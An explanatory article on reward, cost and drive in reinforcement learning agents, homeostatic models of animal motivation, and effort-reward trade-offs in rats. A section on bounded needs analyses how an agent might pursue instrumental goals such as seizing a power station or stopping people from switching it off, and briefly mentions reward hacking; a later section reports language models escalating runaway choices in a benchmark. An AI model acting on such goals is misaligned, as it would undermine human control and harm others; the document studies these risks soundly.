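# Intrinsic motivation and cost-weighted reward in learning agents

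## Rewards, costs and drives in a learning agent

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and adjusts its later behaviour based on the results. Reinforcement learning trains such agents by trial and error, using a single number, the reward, to measure how well they are doing. Designers usually attach the reward to an outcome they want, such as a delivered parcel. They can also add rewards that depend on the agent's own condition or learning, such as a bonus for reaching a new place, and subtract penalties for whatever its actions use up or break. Intrinsic motivation usually means behaviour driven by the internal rewards. Cost-weighted reward is the reward left after subtracting the penalties. Psychologists and neuroscientists study the same trade-off between reward and effort in animals and people, who will do only a limited amount of work for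 food.

### How reinforcement learning works

At every time step, a robot that delivers parcels is in some state, which includes its position, its battery charge and whether it is carrying anything. It chooses an action, such as driving forward or waiting, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward. The robot's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Learning means changing the policy so that the robot collects more reward in the long run. Nobody tells the robot which action would have been right, so it has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what reward they bring, and every trial takes time away from the actions it has already learned are good.

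Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. The quantity the agent tries to maximise is therefore the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ is the one after, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. With γ at 0, only r₁ counts.

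The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. Reward measures only what is good now, so an agent that plans ahead chooses by value. The value of a state equals the expected reward on the next step plus γ times the value of the state that follows. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot is three steps from the customer's door, where each step scores −1 for energy and arrival scores 10. One step from the door, the value is 10 − 1 = 9. Two steps away it is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, and at the start it is −1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 5.39. A robot that does not know these values can estimate them from experience, correcting each estimate towards the reward it then receives plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

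A critic is a learned component that makes predictions of this kind. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, explains why it helps: a rise in predicted return can act as a reward in its own right, so learning need not wait for the end of the journey. (He also gives the name "critic" to the mechanism that issues the reward in the first place. Here the word means only the learned predictor.)

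Standard theory takes the reward as given. Barto explains where it comes from by separating the learning component from the animal or robot that contains it. A pat on the head happens in the outside world, but it affects learning only after a nervous system has turned it into a reward signal. In this sense, all reward signals arise inside the organism. The parcel robot likewise needs a mechanism that registers a delivery and outputs the number 10. The learning algorithm treats this number the same way whether it stands for a parcel, a full battery or a new street.

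### Two rewards and two costs

The source matters a good deal to a designer, though. Four terms distinguish the sources, in which "agent" means the whole robot or animal, including its body and any battery.

| Term | Meaning | For the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| External reward | The number the agent receives for the outcome its designer or environment pays for; many authors write "extrinsic reward" | 10 for a delivery |
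| Intrinsic reward | A reward that depends on the agent's own states or learning | A bonus for entering an unmapped street |
| Intrinsic cost | What acting uses up in the agent itself: energy, time, computation, wear | Battery charge |
| Extrinsic cost | What the environment or designer charges for an action: a fine, a price, damage to other things | Trampled flowers |

The two costs differ in how easily an agent can learn to avoid them. A robot with a flat battery can't deliver parcels, so it may learn to save energy even if its designer doesn't penalize energy use. Trampling flowers doesn't affect later deliveries, so the robot has no reason to go around them unless someone measures the damage and includes it in the reward.

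The literature uses "intrinsic" in several conflicting senses. Psychologists apply it to the reason for an activity, so a person who paints for pleasure has an intrinsic motive, while a person who paints for a prize has an extrinsic one. Whether a motive is intrinsic is separate from where it arises. Hunger arises inside the body, but *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) classes it as extrinsic. The paper follows a test from Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, under which a motive is intrinsic if it depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever that information is about. An extrinsic reward comes from a fixed function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's earlier experience there. A novelty bonus is intrinsic under this test because it shrinks as a place becomes familiar.

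*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic rewards by their relation to the task. In this account, extrinsic rewards relate directly to the objective a supervisor has set, while intrinsic rewards are often independent of any particular task and encourage generally useful behaviour such as exploration. Barto doubts that the two can be cleanly separated. Drawing on simulations in which Singh and colleagues searched for good reward functions, he proposes a continuum. Eating lies towards one end because it serves survival directly, and play lies towards the other because it serves survival through a long and uncertain chain of effects.

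The table sorts rewards by their inputs, which is cruder than any of these tests but easier to apply to software. By this criterion, a reward for relieving hunger is intrinsic because it depends on the agent's own state, although Aubret and colleagues would classify it as extrinsic.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he proposed the design, uses "intrinsic cost" differently, to mean a fixed component that scores an agent's discomfort. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the component covers damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded constraints on its behaviour, and the agent's ultimate goal is to keep the score low over the long run. A trainable critic predicts the future score. In colloquium slides, LeCun (2022) describes the component's contents as "hard-wired drives and behaviors". A cost is intrinsic in his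 sense if training cannot alter it. His component could include a ban on entering flower beds, whereas the table classes damage to the flowers as an extrinsic cost. The component is therefore broader than intrinsic cost in the table's sense, and it appears here as the Intrinsic Cost module, always with capitals.

### Net motivation

The common way to combine rewards is to add them up with weights. Aubret and colleagues write the agent's reward as r = αr_int + βr_ext, where α and β set how much the intrinsic and extrinsic parts count. Subtracting the two costs gives the general form:

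net motivation = (chance of success × external reward) + weighted intrinsic reward − weighted intrinsic cost − weighted extrinsic cost

or, in symbols,

M = pR + uI − vC − wD

Each course of action open to the agent has its own net motivation, M, and the agent compares these values. The cost weights v and w convert costs into units of reward. If w is 2, one unit of damage cancels two units of reward. The chance of success, p, multiplies only the external reward, because the robot spends its energy whether or not the customer is at home. If a cost is uncertain, C or D stands for the expected amount.

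This is a common notation for comparing models from different fields. No single author proposed it as a law, and most models leave out at least one term. It describes the rewards and costs an agent faces, which may differ from the agent's own motives after training.

Practical reward functions often combine rewards with penalties. Yu and colleagues give the example of the walker, a simulated two-legged body in a widely used set of test tasks. It is rewarded for surviving and moving forward, and penalized for driving its joints hard (the control cost). The designer chooses all the weights, and Yu and colleagues warn that a badly made reward function can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent finds a way to collect the reward without doing what the designer meant.

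Suppose the parcel robot is certain to deliver its parcel, and delivery is worth 10. Taking the road uses 3 units of energy. Crossing a flower bed uses 1 unit of energy and does 4 units of damage. Energy has a weight of 1, and there is no intrinsic reward. With a damage weight of 1, the road scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the flower bed scores 10 − 1 − 4 = 5, so the robot takes the road. With a damage weight of 0.25, the flower bed scores 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, so the robot crosses it instead. The two routes tie at a weight of 0.5. The reward for delivery is the same in every case, but a lower damage weight reduces how much extra energy the robot will use to avoid the same damage.

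Discounting can have the same effect without any change to the damage weight. Suppose the road takes three steps, each using 1 unit of energy, and the flower bed takes one step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the road is worth 5.39, as worked out above, and the flower bed is worth 5 at full damage weight. At a factor of 0.8, the road's value falls to 6.4 − 2.44 = 3.96, while the flower bed's stays at 5 because everything there happens on the first step. The less patient robot therefore tramples the flowers.

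### Why scale matters only relative to cost

Multiplying every reward and cost in the parcel example by ten gives the road a total of 70 and the flower bed a total of 50, so the robot still takes the road. Multiplying both totals by the same positive number never changes which is larger. We therefore can't infer from a reward of a million that an agent is strongly motivated unless we also know its total costs.

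Multiplying the reward alone does not affect the choice between road and flower bed, because both routes end in a delivery and earn the same extra reward. It does change how much energy use and damage the robot will accept to make a delivery. Suppose the road is closed, the flower bed is fenced off, and the only remaining route runs through a greenhouse, using 1 of energy and causing 12 of damage. With a reward of 10 and a damage weight of 1, the trip scores 10 − 1 − 12 = −3, so the robot does better to stay at home, which scores 0. If the reward is doubled and the damage weight stays at 1, the trip scores 20 − 1 − 12 = 7, and the robot drives through the greenhouse.

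Dividing that last sum by two gives 10 − 0.5 − 6 = 3.5, which is the old reward with both cost weights halved. The division doesn't change which option the agent chooses. Raising the reward is therefore equivalent to lowering every cost weight by the same factor, so the strength of a motive has meaning only relative to cost.

Yu and colleagues combine rewards as r = λr_int + (1 − λ)r_ext, so that the two weights add to 1. This loses nothing when the agent's objective contains only these rewards, because only the ratio between the weights affects its choices. If a designer then subtracts a separate energy penalty, the overall size of the reward also matters, because rescaling the rewards without rescaling the penalty would change the agent's behaviour.

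The argument assumes an agent that always takes the option with the highest score, but many learning agents choose partly at random. In a common scheme, the odds between two options depend on the exponential of the gap between their scores. With a gap of 2, as between road and flower bed, such an agent takes the road about 88 per cent of the time. Doubling all the rewards and costs without changing the randomness setting keeps the ranking the same but raises that figure to about 98 per cent.

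### What an agent is driven towards, and how hard it tries

Barto describes motivation as the processes that influence "the arousal, strength, and direction of behavior". Direction and strength can vary separately. Barto recounts a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer in which rats learned to run down an alley for food. Hungry rats consistently ran faster than well-fed ones. A third group trained hungry but was tested well fed. These rats slowed down at once, before they could have learned that food is worth less to them when they are full. They still ran down the same alley for the same food, but with less effort.

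An agent's drives determine the direction of its motivation. A drive is a lasting tendency, built in or learned, to seek or avoid some kind of state, and it persists from one calculation of net motivation to the next. To identify an agent's drives, we look for the outcomes that carry any reward or cost for it.

Effort is the amount of resources an agent commits to a task. Researchers measure it as force, speed, time or, in language models, tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces one after another). In the formula, effort is part of the choice, because trying harder usually raises both the chance of success and the cost. Suppose the parcel robot can drive slowly, with a 60 per cent chance of arriving before the customer leaves and an energy cost of 2, or fast, with a 90 per cent chance and a cost of 4. For a parcel worth 10, driving fast gives an expected net reward of 5, compared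 with 4 for driving slowly. For a parcel worth 5, driving slowly is better, with 1 compared with 0.5. The extra speed adds 0.3 to the chance of success and 2 to the cost, so it is worthwhile only when the parcel is worth more than 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 6.7. Below that value the robot still makes the trip, but slowly. If the parcel is worth less than 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3, even the slow trip's cost exceeds its expected reward, and the robot does better to stay where it is.

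## Agents rewarded for meeting their own needs

The parcel robot earns 10 for every delivery, however many it has already made, but the value of food to an animal depends on how hungry it is. Mollenauer's rats slowed down when they were full, although the food at the end of the alley had not changed. In the 1940s the American psychologist Clark Hull made this dependence on need the basis of a general theory. In his theory, a need, such as a lack of water, creates a state of tension called a drive. The drive supplies the energy for behaviour, and learning directs it, because the animal becomes more likely to repeat an action that reduces the drive.

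Drive-reduction theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but several findings were hard to reconcile with it. Edward Tolman's rats explored a maze that held no food. When food later appeared at the end, they soon ran the maze as well as rats that had found food there from the start, so they must have learned the layout without reducing any hunger. Harry Harlow's monkeys repeatedly took mechanical latches apart for no reward except, apparently, the activity itself. Even eating, Hull's best case, fit the theory poorly, because animals eat before they run short of energy, and an injection of food into a vein does not reward them, although it meets the need.

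### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, rebuilt Hull's idea as a reinforcement learning model. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other quantities within narrow limits. The model treats an animal's internal state as a list of such quantities, h₁, h₂ and so on. Each has a set point, written h*, which is its ideal level. The drive is a single number for the distance between the whole state and the set points:

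D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

"Drive" here means the strength of the tendency at one moment. Keramati and Gutkin leave n and m open but require n > m > 1. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that follows it:

reward = D before − D after

When drive rises, the agent receives a negative reward equal in size to the increase. This reward is intrinsic in the sense used here, and the model has no separate penalty for effort.

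For a single quantity with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the gap. If the set point is 10, the drive is (10 − level)², and a meal that raises the level by 2 has the following values.

| Level before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 36 to 16 | 20 |
| 8 to 10 | 4 to 0 | 4 |
| 10 to 12 | 0 to 4 | −4 |

The same meal gives five times as much reward at level 4 as at level 8, and a negative reward at level 10, so a full animal stops eating without an extra rule in the model. This satiation explains why some safety researchers propose satisfying an AI system's unwanted drives using few resources. LeCun would include hunger among the discomforts built into his Intrinsic Cost module.

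Making n larger than m makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If n equalled m, the drive for a single quantity would equal the gap, and every mouthful below the set point would give the same reward. Making m larger than 1 means that one unmet need reduces the reward for meeting another. With n = 4 and m = 2 as before, suppose a meal narrows the food gap from 4 to 2. If the animal isn't thirsty, the drive falls from 16 to 4, so the reward is 12. If it also has a water gap of 6, the drive falls only from about 39.4 to 36.2, and the reward for the same meal is about 3.2. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

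### How the model fits animal behaviour

An animal learns from a mouthful of food long before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the animal uses taste and smell to estimate how the food will change its internal state. The reward depends on this estimate, while the internal state changes by the actual amount. This would explain why food injected into a vein isn't rewarding, since the animal never tastes it.

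A 1969 experiment by David McFarland separates the two effects. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected it and introduced a yellow key, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in another. The first group switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then slowed down. The second group did not switch. Simulated agents behave the same way. Their pecking rises as they learn what the yellow key does and falls as their thirst decreases, and water that bypasses the mouth has an estimated value of zero. McFarland also found that the total amount of water, delivered by either route, determined when the animals stopped.

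Because reward depends on the estimated effect of food, an agent can be rewarded for food that doesn't meet its needs. Saccharin tastes like sugar but supplies no energy. In the model, an agent that overestimates saccharin is rewarded for every sip while its energy level stays the same, so it has no reason to stop until it corrects the estimate. Keramati and Gutkin model very palatable food similarly, by adding a fixed bonus T to the reward. With a squared drive and meals of size K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). In the example above, a bonus of 8 on meals of 2 moves the set point from 10 to 12, so the agent still stops eating, but later than it should.

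The model also covers animals that act before a need arises. Ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. In an experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, rats received a distinctive cue before each daily ethanol injection, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learn the same response, because warming up at the cue keeps their temperature closer to normal over the following hours than doing nothing would.

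Earlier models multiply the size of a meal by the animal's deprivation, so doubling the meal always doubles the reward. Under the squared drive, by contrast, an agent at level 8 gets a reward of 4 from a meal of 2, 0 from a meal of 4, and −12 from a meal of 6. Keramati and Gutkin also predict a burst of lever-pressing when the experimenter secretly cuts each portion from 1 gram to an eighth of a gram, because the animal waits its usual time and then finds that one portion no longer makes up its deficit. Older models of homeostasis predict that the rate rises directly to a new steady level, without a burst. Later work has applied the theory to dopamine responses in animals short of salt, in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), and to eating habits over longer periods, in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors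 using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024).

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory applies only to rewards that affect a bodily quantity the animal regulates, which leaves out novelty and company. It therefore does not cover Tolman's rats or Harlow's monkeys.

### Why collecting the reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its drive as low as possible over time. Suppose the drive starts at D₀ and then takes the values D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on until the agent reaches its set point, where the drive is zero. The discounted sum of rewards is

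(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after D₀ appears twice, first with a minus sign and then, one step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The second bracket is the discounted sum of drives. The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1, so maximizing the total reward means minimizing that sum.

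Two routes from level 4 to level 10 show why the discount matters. The direct route goes through 6 and 8 and gives rewards of 20, 12 and 4. A detour goes down to 2, then up to 6 and 10, and gives rewards of −28, 48 and 16. Both add up to 36, so an agent that doesn't discount has no reason to prefer either, even if level 2 is close to death. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 34.04 for the direct route and 28.16 for the detour. Discounting therefore protects the agent by favoring the safer route, although it made the parcel robot trample the flowers. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the need for a stable body is a reason for animals to discount.

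The factor (1 − γ) in the formula shrinks the drives but not any penalty added for effort. At a discount factor of 0.9, an energy penalty of 1 deters an agent rewarded for falls in drive as much as a penalty of 10 would deter an agent trained directly to keep its drive low. A designer who switches between the two rewards without changing the penalty's weight will get an agent that exerts noticeably less or more effort.

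Learning by trial and error could still kill an animal before it found out which states are dangerous. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point with no knowledge and could move one unit up or down at a time. In a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such agents followed for 1,500 steps each, the furthest any got was 61 units. A long run of wrong moves is unlikely by chance, and each wrong move makes the next one less likely. This protection depends on small, reversible steps, so it would not help a robot that can drive off a cliff in a single action.

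### Simulated agents with needs

Engineers have trained artificial agents on similar rewards. In *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023) simulated a robot with a single drive for energy and gave it one of three rates of energy use. Some versions learned only from reductions in the drive, while others also received a fixed amount of "pleasure" that depended on where they recharged. Pleasure changed behaviour most in robots that used energy slowly, and robots whose survival was at risk ignored it. This may be because, under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, a fixed bonus is small compared with the reduction in drive that an agent very low on energy can get by recharging.

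An agent that is rewarded for relieving a need, but not penalized as the need grows, can gain by neglecting it. Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks with Motivation*, placed an agent in a grid of four rooms, each of which met one need. Every need grew by 1 per step up to a cap. Entering a room gave the agent a reward equal to the current size of the need and reset the need to zero. With a high cap, touring all four rooms earned an average of 3.3 per step, compared with 1 for moving back and forth between two rooms, because each need had nine steps to build up. With a cap of 1, the tour earned only 0.67, and moving between two rooms was better. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised the cap to 10 for one need, which they labelled smoking, and left the others at 1, the network learned to wait five steps elsewhere before each visit. Keramati and Gutkin's reward removes this incentive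 because it penalizes a rise in drive as much as it rewards the later fall, and the penalty comes first.

### Do bounded needs prevent runaway behaviour?

Whylome, an American nonprofit, cited animals in an appeal for funds to develop new motivation systems for AI. It worries about agents that try to maximise their reward. If the US Postal Service rewarded an AI system for every package delivered, the system would have an incentive to deliver as many as it could, by any means and under the loosest definition of "package". Dogs, deer and squid don't spend every spare moment gathering resources, and people with free time watch television. Whylome concludes that animals are not reward maximisers and that an AI system built on some other principle should not pursue a goal without limit, though it might go wrong in other ways.

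The first step of that argument is weak. Keramati and Gutkin's agent maximises reward, yet it rests when it is full. An animal can therefore show restraint and still be a maximiser, provided that what it maximises has a ceiling. A more careful version of the claim keeps the maximising and limits the reward. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, summarises Roland Pihlakas's case for this. He argues that a homeostatic goal has a best zone, beyond which more of the same thing does harm, so each goal has lower stakes and the agent has less reason to take extreme measures.

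How much less depends on what the agent can do about the future. Suppose the agent is at its set point of 10, with a 1 per cent risk each day of a power cut that leaves it at level 4 for that day. Its drive during a power cut would be 36, so its expected drive is 0.36 on every future day. The discounted sum is 0.36 ÷ (1 − γ), and by the formula above the agent's expected total reward is −0.36. If each spare battery halves the remaining risk, the first adds 0.18 to that total, the second 0.09, the third 0.045 and the fourth 0.0225. If buying a battery subtracts 0.02 from the total, the agent buys four and stops. If buying one subtracts nothing, another battery always increases the total.

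The same reasoning applies to taking over the power station, or to stopping people from switching the agent off if its level would drop while it was off. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. A simulated rat can use foresight to warm up before the ethanol arrives, and the same foresight gives a more capable agent a reason to stockpile.

Because this agent's need has a ceiling, perfect security is worth only 0.36 to it, and it will reject any plan whose penalties exceed that. For a parcel maximiser, enough extra parcels can outweigh any fixed penalty. But the bounded agent considers only the penalties that its reward includes. If damage to other people's property has a weight of zero, it will wreck a neighbour's house to get a fifth battery. A designer can set a smaller penalty for an agent with a bounded need, but still has to set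 one. Deer and squid may likewise show restraint in large part because hoarding takes effort and they can plan only a short way ahead.

SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximise, changes the decision rule instead. The designer gives the agent a target, called an aspiration, and the agent chooses its actions so that the expected total of some quantity equals the target. In older "satisficing" designs, the agent must reach at least the target, which it could also do by maximising. SatisfIA's agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach. If the target lies between them, it picks one action with an expected total at or below the target and another with an expected total at or above it, then chooses between them at random, with odds that meet the target on average. An agent that wants four apples from a shop selling packs of three could buy one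 pack with a probability of two thirds and two packs with a probability of one third. After acting, the agent adjusts the target to the new situation and repeats the procedure. SatisfIA proves that this method meets the target on average if the agent's model of the world is correct.

This removes the reason to stockpile. If the aspiration is a 99 per cent chance of having power each day, the agent in the example already meets it and doesn't need a battery. An exact target would require an agent with a 99.9 per cent chance to make its power supply less reliable, but a target range avoids this. Many plans can meet one target, so the designer can also tell the agent to prefer those that change the world least.

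An aspiration-based agent can meet its target on average while producing extreme outcomes. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that has to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature. It could get the expected temperature exactly right by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA's use of intermediate actions is meant to avoid such extremes. A squared drive rules out this gamble without extra rules, since 6 degrees too cold and 6 degrees too hot both give a drive of 36, so the average is 36 rather than 0. However, a homeostatic agent with this drive always has an incentive to seek more certainty, while an aspiration-based agent can have enough certainty but needs extra rules against extremes.

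### Language models with a level to maintain

SatisfIA requires programmers to write the decision rule by hand, which rules out using a single large neural network trained from data. Language models are such networks, and a user who wants one to pursue a bounded goal usually has to describe the goal in words. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested how well this works. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, through four text-only simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model.

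In the simplest homeostasis task, the model controls the level of one quantity in a simulated body. At each step, it replies with a whole number of units to eat. The level rises by that amount and also changes randomly by −5 to +3. Each unit eaten earns 1 point, but if the level is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of distance. Food is unlimited, and the model can't eat a negative amount, so after overeating it can only wait for the level to fall. A second version has two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. The model sees its full history and a separate score for each component of the reward, and the prompt includes the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards". Overeating loses far more points than it earns.

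Both models largely succeeded at controlling one quantity, but with two they sometimes drove one far above its target, often after dozens of sensible steps. In one run, GPT-4o mini controlled both levels well for 41 steps, then kept adding to the second until it finished 227 units too high. The most extreme run shown in the paper began to go wrong at step 8. From step 31 the model ate 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units on successive steps, and with a few interruptions it kept increasing its meals by 5 units until it ate 325 at step 99. The second quantity ended 10,978 units above its target, while the first stayed close to its target throughout. At that distance the penalty is roughly 110,000 points a step, against 325 points for the largest meal.

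In the third task, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two stores, which started at 110 and 120. There was no upper limit on how much was useful, but each further unit in a store earned less than the one before, and the model lost points for any imbalance between the stores. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first store at every step from the eleventh to the last, and finished with 1,076 in one and 154 in the other. By the benchmark's formula, its last 10 units earned about 0.9 points. They would have earned about 6.3 in the neglected store, and the model was losing 460 points a step to the imbalance. Pihlakas and colleagues report that a sentence in the prompt advising balance helped considerably but did not eliminate the problem. Even with the hint, GPT-4o mini once put everything into one store from step 6 onwards. They add that models that start doing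 this usually don't recover.

The models made milder mistakes in the fourth task, harvesting potatoes that regrow. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too many, which slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 and then, in one run, harvested 2, 3 and 4 in rotation, although under the regrowth formula it could have taken 5 every time without reducing the stock.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent answers. They may fall back on maximising when uncertain, or their training may have added up different goals in a way that favours pursuing just one. Long repetition may also push their internal states towards erratic behaviour. Pihlakas and Kuriakose present the results as evidence about behaviour and do not claim to know the mechanism.

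The details of the worst run favour copying as the explanation. Food was unlimited, so a model trying to maximise its points for eating could have asked for a million units at once. Its requests instead rose steadily in fives, which looks more like continuing a number sequence. Copying would also explain the rotation of 2, 3 and 4 potatoes, which didn't maximise anything. That would make the failure less like a hidden drive to get more, though an automated purchasing system that placed ever larger orders by copying would do the same damage.

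The paper does not say how common the problem is. Its tables show only selected failures, but readers can calculate failure rates from the raw logs of all the runs, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose have released. Some runs went well from start to finish, and the two models are much less capable than those of late 2026. The results do not count against Keramati and Gutkin's theory, because the rewards only appeared as text in the prompt and were not used to train the models. A follow-up research plan, *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, proposes a common measure of over-optimisation in language models. A simpler check would be to hide the history from the model. The current levels are enough to choose a sensible amount, so a model that had only been copying its earlier choices should stop escalating, while one that was seeking more food should continue.

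## How animals and people match effort to reward

Keramati and Gutkin's agent values food according to how hungry it is, but their model has no penalty for the effort of getting food. A real rat has to decide whether food is worth working for and, if so, how hard to work. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied both decisions in rats, pigeons and people. Their theories also bear on how strongly designers should motivate an agent when its task gets harder.

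### When a task is worth starting

An agent should start a task only if the expected reward at least covers the cost of the effort:

chance of success × reward ≥ effort cost

This is the formula for net motivation without the intrinsic reward and the extrinsic cost, with a cost weight of 1, for an agent that scores 0 by doing nothing. How fast the required reward rises depends on how the cost grows with effort. Suppose the cost is the square of the effort and the chance of success is 50 per cent. An effort of 3 then has a cost of 9 and needs a reward of 18, while an effort of 6 has a cost of 36 and needs a reward of 72. Doubling the effort therefore quadruples the required reward, whereas the required reward would only double if the cost were proportional to effort.

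When an agent has a worthwhile alternative to a task, the task has to be worth more than that alternative. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, discuss an experiment in which rats ran a T-shaped maze with four food pellets behind a barrier in one arm and one pellet in the other. Hungry rats usually climbed the barrier to get the four pellets. Other rats had lost most of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region that helps control motivation. These rats came to prefer the single pellet.

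Niv and colleagues suggest that the loss of dopamine weakens the learning signal that food produces, perhaps by half. Suppose the effort of the climb offsets the value of two pellets. For a healthy rat, the barrier arm, with four pellets, scores 4 − 2 = 2, and the other arm, with one pellet, scores 1. If the signal is halved, the barrier arm scores 2 − 2 = 0 and the other arm scores 0.5. The rat switches to the other arm, even though the barrier is no higher and the rat still prefers more food to less.

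Experimenters can measure the limit directly by requiring more effort after every reward. In a progressive ratio test, an animal might press a lever once for the first pellet, twice for the second, four times for the third, and so on until it quits. The number of presses at which it quits is its break point. (Some researchers now test AI agents' preferences in a similar way.) Psychologists long read the break point as a measure of how much the animal valued the reward, but *Putting desire on a budget*, a review of dopamine and energy use, points out that it also reflects costs. If cost grows with the square of effort and success is certain, an animal that refuses any effort above 6 might value the food at 36 and have a cost weight of 1, or value it at 18 and have a cost weight of 0.5. Extra dopamine raises the break point, and researchers disagree about whether it makes the reward more attractive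 or the work less off-putting. The break point alone can't settle this because either change would raise it, just as raising a robot's reward is equivalent to lowering its cost weights.

### How fast to work

Niv and colleagues model how a rat chooses both what to do and how fast to do it. The simulated rat repeatedly picks an action, such as pressing a lever, poking its nose into the food tray or grooming, and a time t in which to complete it, during which it can do nothing else. Each action has a fixed cost plus an exertion cost of C/t, so finishing in half the time doubles the exertion cost. Each action also has an opportunity cost of r × t, the reward the rat forgoes during that time, where r is the average net reward it earns per second.

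The fixed cost is the same at every speed. When the delay doesn't affect what happens next, the best delay is therefore the one that minimises

C/t + rt

Waiting longer reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is lowest when a slightly longer delay would save exactly as much exertion as it loses in reward. The first term falls at a rate of C/t² and the second rises at a rate of r, so the two balance when C/t² = r, which gives

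t = √(C/r)

With C at 4, the total costs are as follows.

| Delay | Total cost when r = 1 | Total cost when r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 1 second | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 2 seconds | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| 4 seconds | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 16 = 17 |

The best delay is 2 seconds when r is 1 and 1 second when r is 4. A fourfold rise in the reward rate therefore doubles the rat's speed. (The main text of the paper calls the delay "inversely proportional" to the reward rate, but the appendix derives the square root.)

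The reward rate depends in turn on how fast the rat works. In the simplest case, every press delivers food worth U, eating takes no time and there is no fixed cost. A press then earns U − C/t and takes t seconds, so the reward rate is highest when t = 2C/U. If C is 4 and the food is worth 4, the rat should press every 2 seconds, which earns it 1 per second after subtracting exertion. If the food is worth 8, it should press every second, which earns it 4 per second. Doubling the value of the food therefore doubles the pace, as the two cases in the table show.

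By the same calculation, if the rat has to press twice for each piece of food, each press earns half as much and the best pace halves. To keep the rat pressing at its old pace, the experimenter would have to double the value of the food. The rat can reduce its exertion as much as it likes by slowing down, so exertion alone never gives it a reason to quit. But a fixed penalty for pressing applies at any speed. If pressing takes more out of the rat than the food is worth even when it presses very slowly, the rat should stop.

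Niv and colleagues use the model to explain why hungry rats do everything faster, including things that bring no food, such as grooming or pressing a lever for water. Hunger makes food more valuable, which raises the average reward rate, r, and the best delay for every action depends on r. If grooming has an exertion cost of 16, its best delay falls from 4 seconds to 2 when r rises from 1 to 4. The hungry rat grooms quickly because it loses more reward for each second it delays. Hull attributed such effects to a drive that energises behaviour in general, whereas in this model they follow from the rat making good use of its time.

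The simulated rats also reproduce several standard findings about animals working for food. They press faster for more valuable food and more slowly when each pellet takes more presses. When two levers deliver food at different rates, they divide their presses in roughly the same proportion as the rewards, as pigeons do when pecking at two keys. They press faster when food depends on the number of presses than when it depends on the time since the last pellet, even if both arrangements supply food at the same rate. This is because faster pressing brings the next pellet sooner in the first arrangement, while most of the extra presses are wasted in the second.

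Niv and colleagues propose that the background level of dopamine represents the average reward rate. Salamone's group had found that rats with depleted dopamine in the nucleus accumbens pressed a lever almost as often as healthy rats when one press earned a food pellet, but much less often when a pellet took many presses. Niv and colleagues simulated the depletion by reducing the reward-rate signal to 40 per cent of its true value, and got a similar pattern.

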